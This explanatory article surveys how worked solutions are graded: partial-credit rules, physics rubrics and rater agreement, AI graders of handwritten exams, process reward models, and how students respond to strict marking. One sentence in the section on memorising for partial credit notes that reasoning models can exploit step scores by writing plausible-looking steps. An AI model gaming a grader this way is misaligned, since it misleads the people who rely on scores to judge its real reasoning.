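Huang objects that this rule inflates scores if models reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning, which he says happens frequently in mathematics. The inflation can't exceed the share of solutions with flawed reasoning but a correct answer, (1 − p)g. That share is probably small for formulas, which make up 45% of the answers in Yu and colleagues' test. It could be larger for multiple-choice questions, or for values read from a graph and graded with a wide tolerance.

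Huang relied on human grading instead. His agent, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, earned full marks in all five runs on the 2025 IPhO theory exam. Google released the model after the contest, so its training data may have included the problems. Human graders can catch bad reasoning, but they can't tell whether a model worked out a good solution or remembered it.

Other researchers give marks only for what a model writes down. In *PhysScope*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) present a system that helps models track which physical conditions apply at each stage of a problem. In their main test, multiple-choice and fill-in answers are marked right or wrong, but calculations can also earn marks for steps. They tell the grader, an AI model, not to penalise one arithmetic error more than once and never to reconstruct unwritten work. A bare answer to a calculation can earn only the marks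 reserved for the answer. The teaching assistants in Pittsburgh, by contrast, gave solution E credit for justifications it did not contain.

In their results, the average score of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose from 70% to 90% with one version of the system, but the number of problems on which it earned full marks rose only from 600 to 633 out of 986. A test that gave no partial credit would have missed most of the improvement. But part of the gain in average score may come from the model writing out more of its work, because steps it leaves out earn nothing.

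Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, do the reverse of error carried forward. Their benchmark contains 696 engineering problems, and their grading system, EngJudge, divides each solution into eight stages, such as assumptions, choice of equations, algebra and final answer. Each stage starts with 10 points and loses between 2 and 10 for each error. EngJudge then lowers the score of any stage that depends on earlier ones:

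final stage score = initial stage score × (average final score of the stages it depends on / 10).

If a stage depends on a single earlier stage that scored 3, flawless work in the later stage also scores 3. Wasiq and colleagues left out some links between stages so that EngJudge would not penalise the same error through redundant routes, but an early error still lowers the scores of later stages through the remaining links. The model Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.9 out of 10 overall with this adjustment for earlier errors and 4.1 without it.

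The nine engineering students who evaluated the system preferred the adjusted scores to a plain average of the stage scores in two-thirds of comparisons. Their preference makes sense if the score is meant to show whether someone could rely on the solution, because correct algebra applied to the wrong equation can still produce an unsafe beam. Error carried forward is better for finding out which skills a student or model has, because correct algebra still earns credit when the equation is wrong.

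The table compares how the four scoring rules treat three kinds of solution.

| Scoring rule | Correct answer without working | Correct answer with an invalid step | Early slip, then sound work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQA, ordinary calculations | Usually full marks | Depends on the question's mark scheme | Usually loses one mark |
| Yu and colleagues | Full marks | Full marks | Marks for correct steps |
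| Liu and colleagues, calculations | Marks for the answer only | Marks for the answer and valid steps | One arithmetic error penalised once |
| Wasiq and colleagues | Zero | Loses points at that stage and dependent ones | Loses points at that stage and dependent ones |

The zero in the bottom row comes from a separate rule that deducts 2 points for every missing stage. A bare answer lacks seven of the eight stages, so it would lose 14 points, which is more than the maximum score of 10.

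### What if the answer key is wrong?

The probability formula assumed that valid solutions always give the right answer, but a grader can only check whether an answer matches the answer key, which may be wrong. Huang used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to look for errors in the 2025 IPhO problems and official solutions, and confirmed several of the errors himself.

The curve printed in the galaxy question was wrong. Outside the bulge there is almost no more mass, so the speed of an orbiting object should fall in proportion to 1/√r, where r is its distance from the centre. The printed curve fell faster, which is impossible in a spherical galaxy unless some of the mass is negative. Contestants who read different points accurately would therefore calculate different masses. Those who chose a point close to the bulge would get a mass more than 25% above the official value and lose the mark for it, even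 though they had done nothing wrong. Huang in effect carried the examiners' error forward by changing the scheme to accept any mass within 25% of the value implied by the contestant's chosen point.

Another official solution gave a wrong formula but the right number, which the examiners had evidently calculated from the correct formula. The solution was thus a flawed positive. A grader who compared only the numbers would have treated contestants fairly, but one who checked each line against the solution could have penalised a correct derivation.

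Chandra and colleagues also found, after their final runs, two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they accepted answers under any of the conventions the agents had chosen. They warn that other ambiguities may have gone undetected.

Errors in the key matter more as models improve. Suppose these errors cause 5% of valid solutions to be marked wrong, and g is 0.01. If 30% of a model's solutions are valid, about 2% of the answers marked wrong come from valid solutions. If 95% are valid, the figure is about 49%. When a very strong model's answer doesn't match the key, the grader should therefore read the steps before marking it wrong.

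## Can written steps be graded consistently?

Marks for written solutions depend heavily on who grades them. Six physics instructors at the same university gave solution E marks ranging from 4 to 10 out of 10. A clear rubric and some training bring graders much closer together, but both human and AI graders agree least on work that is partly right.

### The Minnesota rubric

*Assessing student written problem solutions* (Docktor, Dornfeld and colleagues, 2016) presents a rubric that researchers can use to compare how large numbers of students solve problems. It has five categories, each scored from 0 to 5. A 5 means complete and appropriate, a 1 means entirely inappropriate, and a 0 means that something necessary is missing.

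The table applies the rubric to one student's solution. The problem asks for the electric field that would accelerate carbon monoxide ions from rest to 80,000 metres per second over 0.8 metres. For an ion of mass m and charge q that reaches speed v over a distance d, conservation of energy gives a field of mv²/(2qd), which is about 1160 newtons per coulomb here.

| Category | What the rater judges | Score |
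|---|---|---|
| Useful description | Organising the information in words, symbols or pictures | Not applicable |
| Physics approach | Choosing suitable concepts and principles | 5 |
| Specific application of physics | Applying them to this situation | 5 |
| Mathematical procedures | Choosing and following mathematical rules | 4 |
| Logical progression | Staying clear, focused and consistent | 4 |

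The student lost one point for mathematics, for moving a 2 from the bottom of a fraction to the top, and another for using the molecular mass without explanation. The overall score is 18 out of 20, or 90%. If the misplaced 2 carried through to the end, the field would come out four times too large, and a grader who looked only at the answer would give no credit. Raters also don't penalize later steps that follow correctly from an earlier error.

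The rubric has two "not applicable" options. One is for problems that do not call for a category, such as one that already supplies a diagram. The other is for solvers who may have done something without writing it down. The student above drew no picture but chose and applied the right principle, so the rater judged that the student didn't need one. If the physics had been wrong and a picture might have helped, the rater could have scored the missing picture 0.

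Docktor and colleagues call the second option a statement of ignorance. It fits their instruction to raters not to assume that missing reasoning was correct, because the category is left out of the average and the student neither gains nor loses. The rater still has to decide which students needed to write more.

The compromise favours short, correct solutions. Using an earlier version of the rubric, the researchers scored 76 textbook solutions, most very sparse, and 83 fuller ones by a physics instructor. In both sets, nearly all the scores were the maximum or "not applicable". Solution E would probably do well too, but it could get at most 5.5 out of 10 under the Pittsburgh rubric. Two rubrics for scoring reasoning can therefore disagree sharply about a bare solution, even when graders apply each one consistently.

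### How closely do trained raters agree?

In the main test of agreement, an experienced high school teacher and a graduate student who had helped develop the rubric both scored 20 solutions to each of eight exam problems. After each problem, they discussed their scores until they agreed.

Before discussion, they gave exactly the same score 64% of the time on the first problem and 78% on the eighth, with a low of 45% on the fifth. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, especially if both raters gave similar scores to almost everyone. Docktor and colleagues therefore also report weighted kappa,

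κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

which counts each disagreement by the square of its size. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Kappa rose from 0.52 on the first problem to 0.79 on the eighth.

The two raters then rescored the first problem and reached 95% agreement, with a kappa of 0.94. But they had already discussed those solutions a month earlier, so the 78% is a better guide to how well they would agree on new solutions.

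Eight more graduate students, all experienced teaching assistants, trained alone by comparing their scores with the developers' scores for three solutions. The table shows how often their scores matched the developers'.

| Problem and stage | Same score | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, before training | 28% | 74% |
| Mechanics, after training | 44% | 85% |
| Electricity and magnetism, before training | 41% | 81% |
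| Electricity and magnetism, after training | 45% | 88% |

Agreement within one point is a lenient standard on a scale from 0 to 5, since a rater who gave every solution a 4 would meet it whenever the developers gave 3, 4 or 5. Kappa after training was only 0.41 for mechanics and 0.43 for electricity and magnetism. The untrained students were also generous. In mechanics they scored one point above the developers 40% of the time and one point below 6% of the time. Training reduced this imbalance but did not remove it.

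Brief training may be enough for a teacher who wants to see where a class is struggling. For research, the University of Minnesota's *Problem-Solving Rubric* (2012) offers more rigorous training, and raters may need to repeat parts of it.

Raters can agree and still measure the wrong thing, so the researchers compared rubric scores for 918 exam solutions with marks from teaching assistants who didn't know about the rubric. The correlation was 0.82, so the two methods ranked the solutions similarly. The researchers also interviewed eight students to compare their written work with their thinking.

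### What does a reliability of 0.76 mean?

Rodenhausen and Moore (2022), in *Reliability and Validity of an Introductory Physics Problem-Solving Grading Rubric*, tested a rubric meant for everyday grading. Its eight criteria, worth up to 2 points each, include defining variables, solving in symbols before putting in numbers, and reflecting on the answer. Two undergraduate assistants with about four hours of training scored 166 homework solutions from a class of 32 students.

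Rodenhausen and Moore report a reliability of 0.76, but this number measures something different from kappa. It shows whether solutions that score well on one criterion also tend to score well on the others. If all the criteria vary equally and the average correlation between two of them is r, the reliability of a rubric with k criteria is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With eight criteria, a reliability of 0.76 requires an average correlation between criteria of only about 0.28. Sixteen criteria with the same average correlation would have a reliability of 0.86, even if the graders were no more careful. Researchers can calculate the reliability coefficient from a single grader's scores, so it can't show whether two graders agree. It also can't show that the criteria measure skill in physics, because a habit such as writing everything out could raise all eight scores.

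The two assistants' scores were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.98), yet one assistant consistently gave higher marks. Scores can correlate perfectly even if one grader always gives a point more than the other. Most of the difference came from the criterion for reflecting on the answer, and leaving it out made the two sets of scores agree.

Rodenhausen and Moore warn that even when two raters agree well overall, their scores for one student's work can differ by as much as 15%. When one assistant regraded 25 solutions six months later, the scores changed by less than 6%. Comparisons between students are therefore fairer when the same person grades every exam, although that person may still be harsh or lenient.

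### Reasoning that a rubric can miss

Graders may agree on every item in a rubric that leaves out something important. In *Problem-solving rubrics revisited*, Hull, Kuo and colleagues (2013) raise this objection to rubrics based on step-by-step strategies. They want rubrics to attend to how students blend informal ideas about a situation with formal mathematics. Rodenhausen and Moore agree that most rubrics do not assess this.

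A student could solve the falling-stone exercise like this: "The stone gains 10 metres per second every second, so after 2 seconds it is moving at 20. Its speed rose steadily from zero, so it averaged 10 and fell 20 metres." The student has explained where the ½ in d = ½gt² comes from, and may understand the motion better than someone who has memorised the equation. But a grader using Rodenhausen and Moore's rubric could take off points because the solution defines no variables, states no general equation and does no algebra.

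Rodenhausen and Moore accept that experts do not always need to write these things, but they require them because they think the habit helps students learn. They also try to capture the link between ideas and equations by scoring a general law separately from its application to the problem. But a student could write both correctly without showing that they understand how the two are connected. The objection is weaker against the Minnesota rubric, which requires no particular representation and allows intuitive leaps.

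### AI graders on physics exams

More specific criteria seem to help graders agree. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) asked four experienced instructors and OpenAI's GPT-4o to score 20 handwritten answers about a stone thrown from a library roof. The graders gave ten of the answers one overall score for each of six skills, and scored the other ten using a checklist of particular steps and results.

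In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) quote figures from that study for how well the instructors agreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the instructors reached 0.88 with overall scores and 0.94 with the checklist. For mid-level answers, agreement fell to 0.28 with overall scores but only to 0.89 with the checklist. The drop for overall scores is large, but each mid-level figure is based on only part of a set of ten answers. The measure, an intraclass correlation, also tends to be low when answers are similar in quality, because small differences between graders then make up much of the variation. GPT-4o's total scores agreed with the instructors' about as well as the instructors agreed with each other, and its agreement was also lower for mid-level answers.

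In a much larger test, Pathak and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the official rubrics and 10,364 scanned pages of handwritten work by 416 people. The work came from a national Physics Olympiad exam in India, the camp that selects the country's IPhO team, and a university exam in quantum mechanics. Correlations between the model's total scores and the official ones ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. The researchers then studied the disagreements, revised the instructions and repeated the grading. The new correlations ranged from 0.93 to 0.96.

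At the camp, 26 candidates competed for five places. In both rounds, the model's top five were the same five students the examiners had chosen, in a different order. The selection was already over, so the model did not influence it. Such a match is very unlikely to be luck, but each candidate had taken five papers, so errors could average out. On the national exam, which had only one paper, the model identified just three of the official top ten in the first round and seven in the second.

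Agreement was also weaker on individual parts of questions. In the second round, the model gave the exact official mark for 70% of all parts, but for only 33% of those where the examiners had given partial credit. It generally gave higher marks than the examiners. It sometimes gave marks for plausible symbols or diagrams, or too much credit for an answer that looked correct despite serious errors in the reasoning.

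Vague rubrics caused some of these mistakes. One rubric allotted half a point for the "correct shape" of a graph, and the model awarded it to graphs that curved the wrong way, even though it had the correct graph for comparison. After the researchers specified which lines should be vertical and how the others should bend, the model stopped making this mistake in the cases they had identified.

The second round may overstate the improvement, because the researchers tested their revised instructions on the same scripts they had used to find the problems. They also had no independent second set of human marks, so some of the remaining disagreement may be no greater than the disagreement between two examiners. They recommend using AI as a second reader under an examiner's control. The model's confidence helps the examiner decide what to check, but it isn't sufficient. The model graded 1,724 question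 parts from the camp with high confidence and did not flag them for review, yet 87 of those grades differed from the official mark by more than a point.

### Separate scores for answers and steps

AI models also grade other models' physics solutions. *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao et al., 2026) tested 18 models, all older than GPT-6 Astra, on 11,586 problems from Olympiad training materials. The answer score is the percentage of correct final answers. For the process score, three AI judges divide each solution into steps and give each step 1, 0.5 or 0. The students in the table had trained for Olympiads. Two or three of them attempted each problem, and their scores use the best attempt.

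| Solver | Answer score | Process score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained students | 48.5 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| Grok-4.2 | 33.7 | 47.6 | 13.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 49.6 | 21.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 7.5 | 20.2 | 12.7 |

Every model scored higher on steps than on answers, as expected when one wrong step can make the answer wrong. The ranking also depends on the score, with Grok-4.2 first on answers and Claude Opus 4.6 first on steps.

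The gap can hide solutions that have correct answers but flawed steps. Xu and colleagues report that Grok-4.2 "fully completes" 21.8% of the problems, although it answered 33.7% correctly. If completing a problem means getting full credit for every step, the judges found fault with at least a third of the solutions with correct answers.

Some of those faults may be matters of opinion. Two human experts who graded 400 solutions had an agreement rate of 0.95, while pairs of AI judges ranged from 0.81 to 0.87. In one disputed solution, a model used a standard formula to find the entropy change when a hot ball and a cold ball touch. A human expert gave the step full credit, but GPT-5.2 gave it half because the solution did not explain the reversible path behind the formula. Both accepted the final answer and disagreed only about how much explanation the step needed.

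### How do process reward models get their labels?

People can label the steps that a PRM learns from, but even experts often disagree about where a solution goes wrong. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics to find the first error in solutions written by AI models. Three experts checked each solution, and if they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mainly for lack of agreement. Among the remaining flawed solutions to the hardest problems, the first three experts had agreed on only 48%, even with reference solutions to help them.

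The experts marked only the first error because it is unclear what counts as correct after that. If a solution wrongly finds x = 2 and then uses 2 without making another mistake, the later steps could be graded as correct because the algebra is valid, or as incorrect because x is not 2.

A cheaper method needs only an answer key. A model starts from the step in question and writes several continuations, and the step's score is the share that end correctly:

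step score = continuations with the correct answer / all continuations.

This method can approve a wrong step. Suppose a solution to the falling-stone exercise starts with Ana's equation, d = gt. A model that puts in the numbers will get the correct answer, 10 × 2 = 20 metres, every time, so the wrong equation gets a perfect score. Ben's correct equation, d = ½gt², would score lower if any continuation failed to square the time, as Ben did.

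A model may also notice a mistake and recover from it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, generated eight continuations from each step and got the best results by approving a step if any continuation reached the correct answer. If each continuation has a 10% chance of success, this rule approves the step about 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), whether the step is wrong and the model occasionally recovers or the step is right and the rest of the problem is hard. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the method estimates the chance of future success, while a process reward model is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct.

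They compared the two methods with a third, in which an AI judge labels each step directly. They trained PRMs on each kind of label and tested them on ProcessBench, where a grader must find the first error or approve the whole solution. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the right step and b is the share of valid solutions it approves, its score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A grader that approves everything scores 0. The last column of the table shows a more common test, in which the PRM picks the best of eight solutions and the researchers check only its final answer.

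| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | F1 on ProcessBench | Correct answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best F1 with the fewest examples. They came from a different set of solutions, so the comparison is inexact, but the first two rows used the same solutions and differ only in their labels. The order is reversed in the last column, although the differences there are small. Taking the most common of the eight answers did better, at 66.2%. A test that checks only answers can't penalise a PRM for approving flawed positives.

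Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the AI judge put the first error in the same place. Training on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, worked about as well as training on all of the AI judge's labels. Their largest PRM, trained on data filtered this way, reached an F1 of 78.3.

### Can step graders catch flawed positives?

A step grader could add most to an answer check on flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the correct answer but contain an error. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the solutions with correct answers to grade-school problems contained an error, compared with 51.8% for the hardest set of Olympiad-level problems. The latter figure is far higher than *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found, but ProcessBench used solutions from a mix of strong and weak models, none newer than 2024.

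Zhang and colleagues' largest PRM found the first error in about 66% of ProcessBench's 521 flawed positives. A smaller PRM trained on human labels found it in 33%, and one trained on an open set of continuation labels found it in 4%. Several other PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they were largely judging the answer.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a strong step grader without step labels. Their method, TIPS, has a model write a critique of a solution, label each step and then predict whether the final answer is correct. Only that prediction affects the reward. The idea is that a model that checks the steps carefully will judge the answer better, so training should reinforce careful checking.

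After training on about 3,200 solutions, a small model's F1 on ProcessBench rose from 60.3 to 85.2. It outscored Zhang and colleagues' much larger process reward model, as well as two general models that Fan and colleagues prompted to grade solutions, GPT-5.4 (79.4) and Claude Opus 4.7 (79.3). OpenAI's older reasoning model o1-mini scored higher than all of these, at 87.9.

The critique seems to be essential. When Fan and colleagues trained a similar model to give labels without first writing a critique, its F1 rose by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with a critique. This may help reconcile TIPS with *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which concludes that step labels remain particularly important for locating errors. In that paper, a PRM trained on many step labels performed best on ProcessBench, but the comparison did not include TIPS.

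A grader can get a high F1 without catching any flawed positives. One that approved all 521 of them but made no other mistakes would average 88.8 on ProcessBench, more than TIPS or o1-mini. On the hardest set, a grader that approved every flawed positive could score at most 79.4. TIPS scored 80.0 there, so it must catch some of them.

Flawed positives are also a weak point in the training method. Fan and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a critique must reveal about the steps:

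information about the steps ≥ initial uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty left by wrong predictions − uncertainty about the answer once the steps are known.

The last term is small if valid steps lead to right answers and invalid steps to wrong ones. Flawed positives, which reach the right answer through invalid steps, make it larger. A critique that finds the error in such a solution and therefore predicts that the answer is wrong receives no reward, while one that misses the error and approves the answer receives full reward.

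The link between steps and results is also looser when AI agents use tools, since an agent can fail by leaving something out without taking any clearly wrong step. On these tasks, TIPS raised the same small model's accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Even in mathematics, training sometimes improved the wrong skill. For example, the older model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at predicting whether answers were correct, while its ability to find the faulty step peaked early and then declined.

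## How do students respond when written steps earn marks?

Students learn more when they explain their steps, but marks for steps can lead them to write reasoning they don't understand. Few studies isolate the effect of the marks. The largest gains come from an engineering course at Michigan State University that gave no credit for a solution with a conceptual mistake, but the course also changed its exams, teaching and homework. A similar experiment at Cornell University found smaller differences that could be due to chance.

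### Does explaining help students learn?

Psychologists call it self-explanation when learners work out for themselves why a step in a solution or a sentence in a text makes sense. *Self-Explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989) was an early study of how students do this in physics. Its eight students had never taken a college physics course, and each spent 8 to 29 hours on the study, learning mechanics from a textbook and solving problems. The researchers invited them to explain what they had understood after every line of three worked examples.

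One example showed a block hanging from strings that met at a knot. The textbook told readers to analyse the knot but did not explain why. A student who explains this choice has to see that all three strings pull on the knot, and that the pulls must cancel because the knot stays still. The better students offered many explanations of this kind, connected them to principles in the text and noticed when they did not understand something. The weaker students explained too little and later relied heavily on the examples when solving problems.

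The study could not show whether explaining made students better or whether better students explained more. Later experiments prompted some students to explain and compared them with others. Kiran Bisra and her colleagues at Simon Fraser University combined 69 such results in a meta-analysis. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports that the average benefit was 0.55 standard deviations and that the explanations were usually written. If scores follow a bell curve, an average student in the prompted groups would outscore about 71% of students in the other groups.

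The size of the benefit varied. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists an effect size of 0.48 for students who explained while solving problems and 0.79 for those who explained while studying a text. Prompts that asked students to justify something, as many physics exams do, had an effect size of 0.42. In mathematics, there is much less evidence that the benefit lasts or appears in ordinary classrooms.

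LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* describes an experiment that compared students who produced their own explanations with students who read someone else's. Preliminary results favoured those who produced their own. If this holds up, model solutions can't fully replace asking students to explain.

This research tested the effect of prompts to explain. Teachers who give marks for explanations hope the marks will have the same effect. Marshman and colleagues cite evidence that students whose teachers required effective problem-solving approaches did significantly better on complex problems than matched students with similar course grades. *Instructional Strategies that Foster Effective Problem-Solving* (2023) recommends giving students credit for outlining a solution before they carry it out.

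Some students write out work even when only the answer earns marks. In *Helping students learn effective problem solving strategies by reflecting with peers* (2016), students who did well on an entirely multiple-choice final exam had drawn diagrams and done scratch work on significantly more problems than students who did poorly. The writing may have helped them, or stronger students may write more.

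### Marks for following a template

*An equitable and effective approach to introductory mechanics* (Burkholder, Salehi and colleagues, 2021) describes a ten-week physics course that graded how students approached problems. The course enrolled 96 students and gave preference to those with the least preparation. Students solved realistic problems, such as choosing a spring that could launch a pinball to the top of the machine. They followed a template for drawing the situation, identifying relevant concepts, stating their assumptions, planning a solution, estimating the answer, carrying out the plan and checking the result.

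Students typically had to use the template for three of their five weekly homework problems. The template steps counted for part of the mark, so students could earn credit for reasonable assumptions as well as an accurate answer. On quizzes, students were encouraged but not required to use the template.

After the course, Burkholder and colleagues scored each student's work on homework problems from the first, fourth and ninth weeks. The average score rose from 45% to 55%. Scores for planning a solution rose from 55% to 82%, and scores for following the plan rose from 60% to 75%. But by the ninth week, scores for representing the problem had fallen from 70% to about 48%, because the students' drawings had become less detailed. The researchers suggest that the students could picture the later problems more easily and relied less on drawings.

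The problems also covered different physics, which may explain part of the changes. Without a comparison group, the researchers can't separate the effect of the marks from the effects of practice, feedback and ten weeks of teaching.

Early in the course, students who used the template well could not count on a better mark for it. The correlation between the teaching assistants' marks and the researchers' scores was only 0.29 at first and later rose to 0.69, which means that the variation they shared grew from about 8% to just under half. The researchers attributed the improvement to their own "nagging".

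On final exams in introductory physics, students who use more elements of a template tend to solve problems more successfully, but the relationship depends on the type and difficulty of the problem. Writing out a plan may not help much when a student already sees how to reach the answer.

### Memorising for partial credit

Students can also earn marks for steps without learning to solve the problem. Averill, Roccabianca and Recktenwald (2019), in *A Multi-Instructor Study of Assessment Techniques in Engineering Mechanics Courses*, describe a common strategy in which students memorise solutions from homework, lectures or old exams. They match each exam question to the closest solution they remember and write it down, adjusting it to look more relevant. Similar problems share many equations and diagrams, so the remembered solution may earn many marks from a grader who rewards a "correct approach".

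Averill and colleagues base this description on informal classroom experiments and hundreds of conversations with students, so they can't say exactly how common the strategy is. ASCB's *Assessment choices* describes separate evidence that many students learn by memorising examples. In a study of introductory chemistry students, an online learning task identified 363 who tended to memorise particular examples and 351 who looked for the underlying rule. But the task didn't measure how students respond to marks.

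*Effect of Mastery-graded Exams on Student Outcomes* (Ritz, Dimiduk and van Paridon, 2020) gives an example of generous marking from Cornell. In some problems about twisted shafts, balancing the forces and moments does not provide enough equations, so students must also work out how far each part twists. A student who writes down some equations of both types can earn substantial credit without recognising what makes the problem different. Reasoning models can exploit step scores in a similar way.

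Suppose an exam has five problems with equal marks. One student solves three perfectly and leaves two blank. Another makes a conceptual mistake in every problem but writes down enough familiar equations to earn 60% on each under generous partial credit. Both students score 60%. If a conceptual mistake instead loses all the marks for that problem, the first student still scores 60% and the second scores zero.

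### A stricter form of partial credit

Averill and colleagues designed a grading system to make memorising less rewarding. Each exam problem could earn only three scores.

| Solution | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, with a complete and clear solution that includes any required diagrams | 100% |
| Wrong answer because of one or two minor errors, with an otherwise correct solution | 80% |
| Wrong answer because of a conceptual error | 0% |

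An error counts as minor only if it is a slip, such as a mistake in algebra or a misread number, and the final answer would have been correct without it. Averill and colleagues treat all other errors as conceptual. *Paper or Silicon* (Ardister, Recktenwald and Roccabianca, 2024) gives examples from a later version of the course, including an invalid force diagram and equations that do not match the student's own diagram.

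To earn full marks in this system, a student needs both a correct answer and a valid solution that supports it. In the falling-stone exercise, Ben used the right equation but forgot to square the time, so he could earn 80%. Ana's wrong equation would earn nothing, even though it gave the right answer. Chloe wrote only "20 m", so she could not earn full marks.

Ardister and colleagues compared this marking with a computer system that checks only answers. If two mistakes cancel, as in solution D to the whirling-stone problem, the computer gives 100%, while a person who notices the mistakes gives 0%.

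At Michigan State, students also had to argue for their partial credit. Graders first gave every problem either 100% or 0%. Students then compared their work with the correct solution, looked for their mistake and submitted a written appeal if they thought the mistake was minor. Students therefore had to diagnose their own errors, which graders would normally do.

Students who could not finish the hardest problem could still earn marks for partial knowledge, because the exams also included short conceptual questions and simple problems, some of which tested a single step of a longer solution.

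### Did strict marking improve results at Michigan State?

Averill and colleagues tested their system in a second-year course on how solid materials deform under loads. The table shows which sections used it and how many students each had.

| Semester | Instructor X | Instructor Y | Instructor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2016 | Standard, 53 | New, 40 | New, 60 |
| Fall 2017 | Standard, 107 | New, 86 | None |
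| Spring 2018 | None | None | New, 125 |
| Fall 2018 | New, 100 | New, 91 | None |

The standard sections had two midterm exams, graded homework and partial credit for a correct approach. The new sections had four or five midterm exams, and students could attempt each one two or three times, for a total of 10 or 12 papers. Students kept their best score on each part. The instructors also taught a step-by-step method, called the Compass, for each type of problem. They assigned homework but did not collect or grade it.

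In 2016–2018, students in the new sections averaged 15 to 30 points higher out of 100 than those in the standard sections. All sections in the same semester took the same final exam. When Instructor X switched to the new system in fall 2018, the average in X's section was 19 to 25 points higher than in the two earlier years and statistically indistinguishable from the average in Instructor Y's section.

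The switch makes it unlikely that Instructor X's teaching alone explains the earlier gap. But X adopted the whole system at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which part helped. Sitting 10 or 12 papers gave students a lot of practice in recalling and using what they had learned. Averill and colleagues think this practice probably played a large role. The Compass may also have helped. Ungraded homework could have helped students who practised seriously and hurt those who skipped it.

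The final exam also suited the new sections. The researchers graded every final with the strict system, which the new sections had used all semester. Students in those sections had also taken midterms structured like the final. Students in the standard sections had earned marks all semester for a correct approach, so they had less reason to check every answer.

The questions on the final changed each semester, although Averill and colleagues kept the difficulty similar. This makes the comparisons of Instructor X's sections over time, and of Instructor Z's spring section with the previous fall's standard section, less exact. In fall 2017, students in the two sections also had significantly different earlier grades, but the researchers considered the difference too small to matter much.

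Averill and colleagues conclude that students adapt how they study to how teachers assess them. Their direct evidence about studying is mostly anecdotal, such as reports from some students that their scores improved after they began reading the textbook and doing the homework. They also warn against making partial credit stricter without the other changes, so they do not present their results as the effect of marking alone.

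### Did the results hold up at Cornell?

Ritz and colleagues tried a similar system at Cornell in fall 2019, comparing 93 students in a strictly graded section with 114 in a standard section. Both sections had only two midterms, the first in the sixth week. Students in the strict section could retake parts of each midterm up to twice, but all three sittings took place within eight days.

The researchers marked the final exam both ways. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the sections did not really differ.

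| Final exam marking | Strict section | Standard section | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous partial credit | 67.5 | 63.9 | 0.128 |
| Strict marking | 51.5 | 46.0 | 0.051 |

Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but the second comes so close that it would be a mistake to conclude the system had no effect. If the researchers used a standard two-sided test, the second result is compatible with a true difference of about 0 to 11 points, and even 11 points is less than the smallest gap at Michigan State.

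At Cornell, where the same exams were marked both ways, strict marking increased the gap between the sections from 3.6 to 5.5 points. If it had a similarly small effect at Michigan State, the choice of rubric for the final could explain only a small part of the gap there. Practice with the exam format or the other changes to the course could still have contributed.

The strict section also had an experienced instructor, while the standard section had a novice. Many students thought this difference mattered a great deal, although the two instructors worked closely together and mostly used the same slides. The two sections' gains on a separate test of concepts did not differ significantly.

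Ritz and colleagues think their weaker results were mainly due to students having fewer exams. Students at Michigan State had exams in two out of every three weeks for much of the study, and had more time to get used to the marking and change how they studied.

Students surveyed at Cornell had mixed responses. Those in the strict section, who did not have to hand in written homework, reported spending an average of 2.6 hours a week on it, compared with 4.3 hours in the standard section. They spent slightly more time on other study, but their total study time was about an hour a week lower. Some said they put off studying until the retakes, and others said the lack of deadlines hurt their motivation. A few reportedly prepared only for the part of the midterm they could not retake and left the rest for later.

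Other responses were closer to what the researchers wanted. Five students said they felt compelled to finish practice problems instead of stopping when they were nearly done. When asked how they approached a new problem, 47% of respondents in the strict section described making a plan, compared with 35% in the standard section. With only 81 responses, that difference could easily be due to chance. Students in the strict section were more likely to find the course more stressful than their other courses, although some found it less stressful.

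### Can required steps discourage good shortcuts?

A rubric can also push students towards a standard method when a simpler one would work, a concern Hull and colleagues raised about rubrics based on step-by-step strategies. Physics teachers often tell students to start with a free-body diagram, which shows one object and the forces acting on it. In *How prompting force diagrams discourages student use of adaptive problem-solving shortcuts* (2015), Kuo, Hallinen and Conlin tested this instruction by giving 140 introductory physics students a handout of review problems. They randomly chose 69 to receive a version that told them to draw free-body diagrams first. The handout was ungraded, so the experiment tested the effect of the instruction, not of marks.

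In one problem, three boxes are tied together in a line, with Liz in the front box, Dan in the middle one and a dog called Rex in the last. Someone pulls the front box so that all three move across a level floor at constant speed. Each box has a mass of 30 kg, including its passenger, and the coefficient of friction is 0.2. How hard does the rope from Liz's box pull on Dan's?

If g is 10 metres per second squared, the friction on each box is

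f = 0.2 × 30 × 10 = 60 N.

The standard method is to draw a separate diagram for each box. The forces on a box must balance because its speed is constant. If T₁ is the pull of the rope between Liz and Dan, and T₂ is the pull of the rope between Dan and Rex, then

Rex's box: T₂ = f = 60 N

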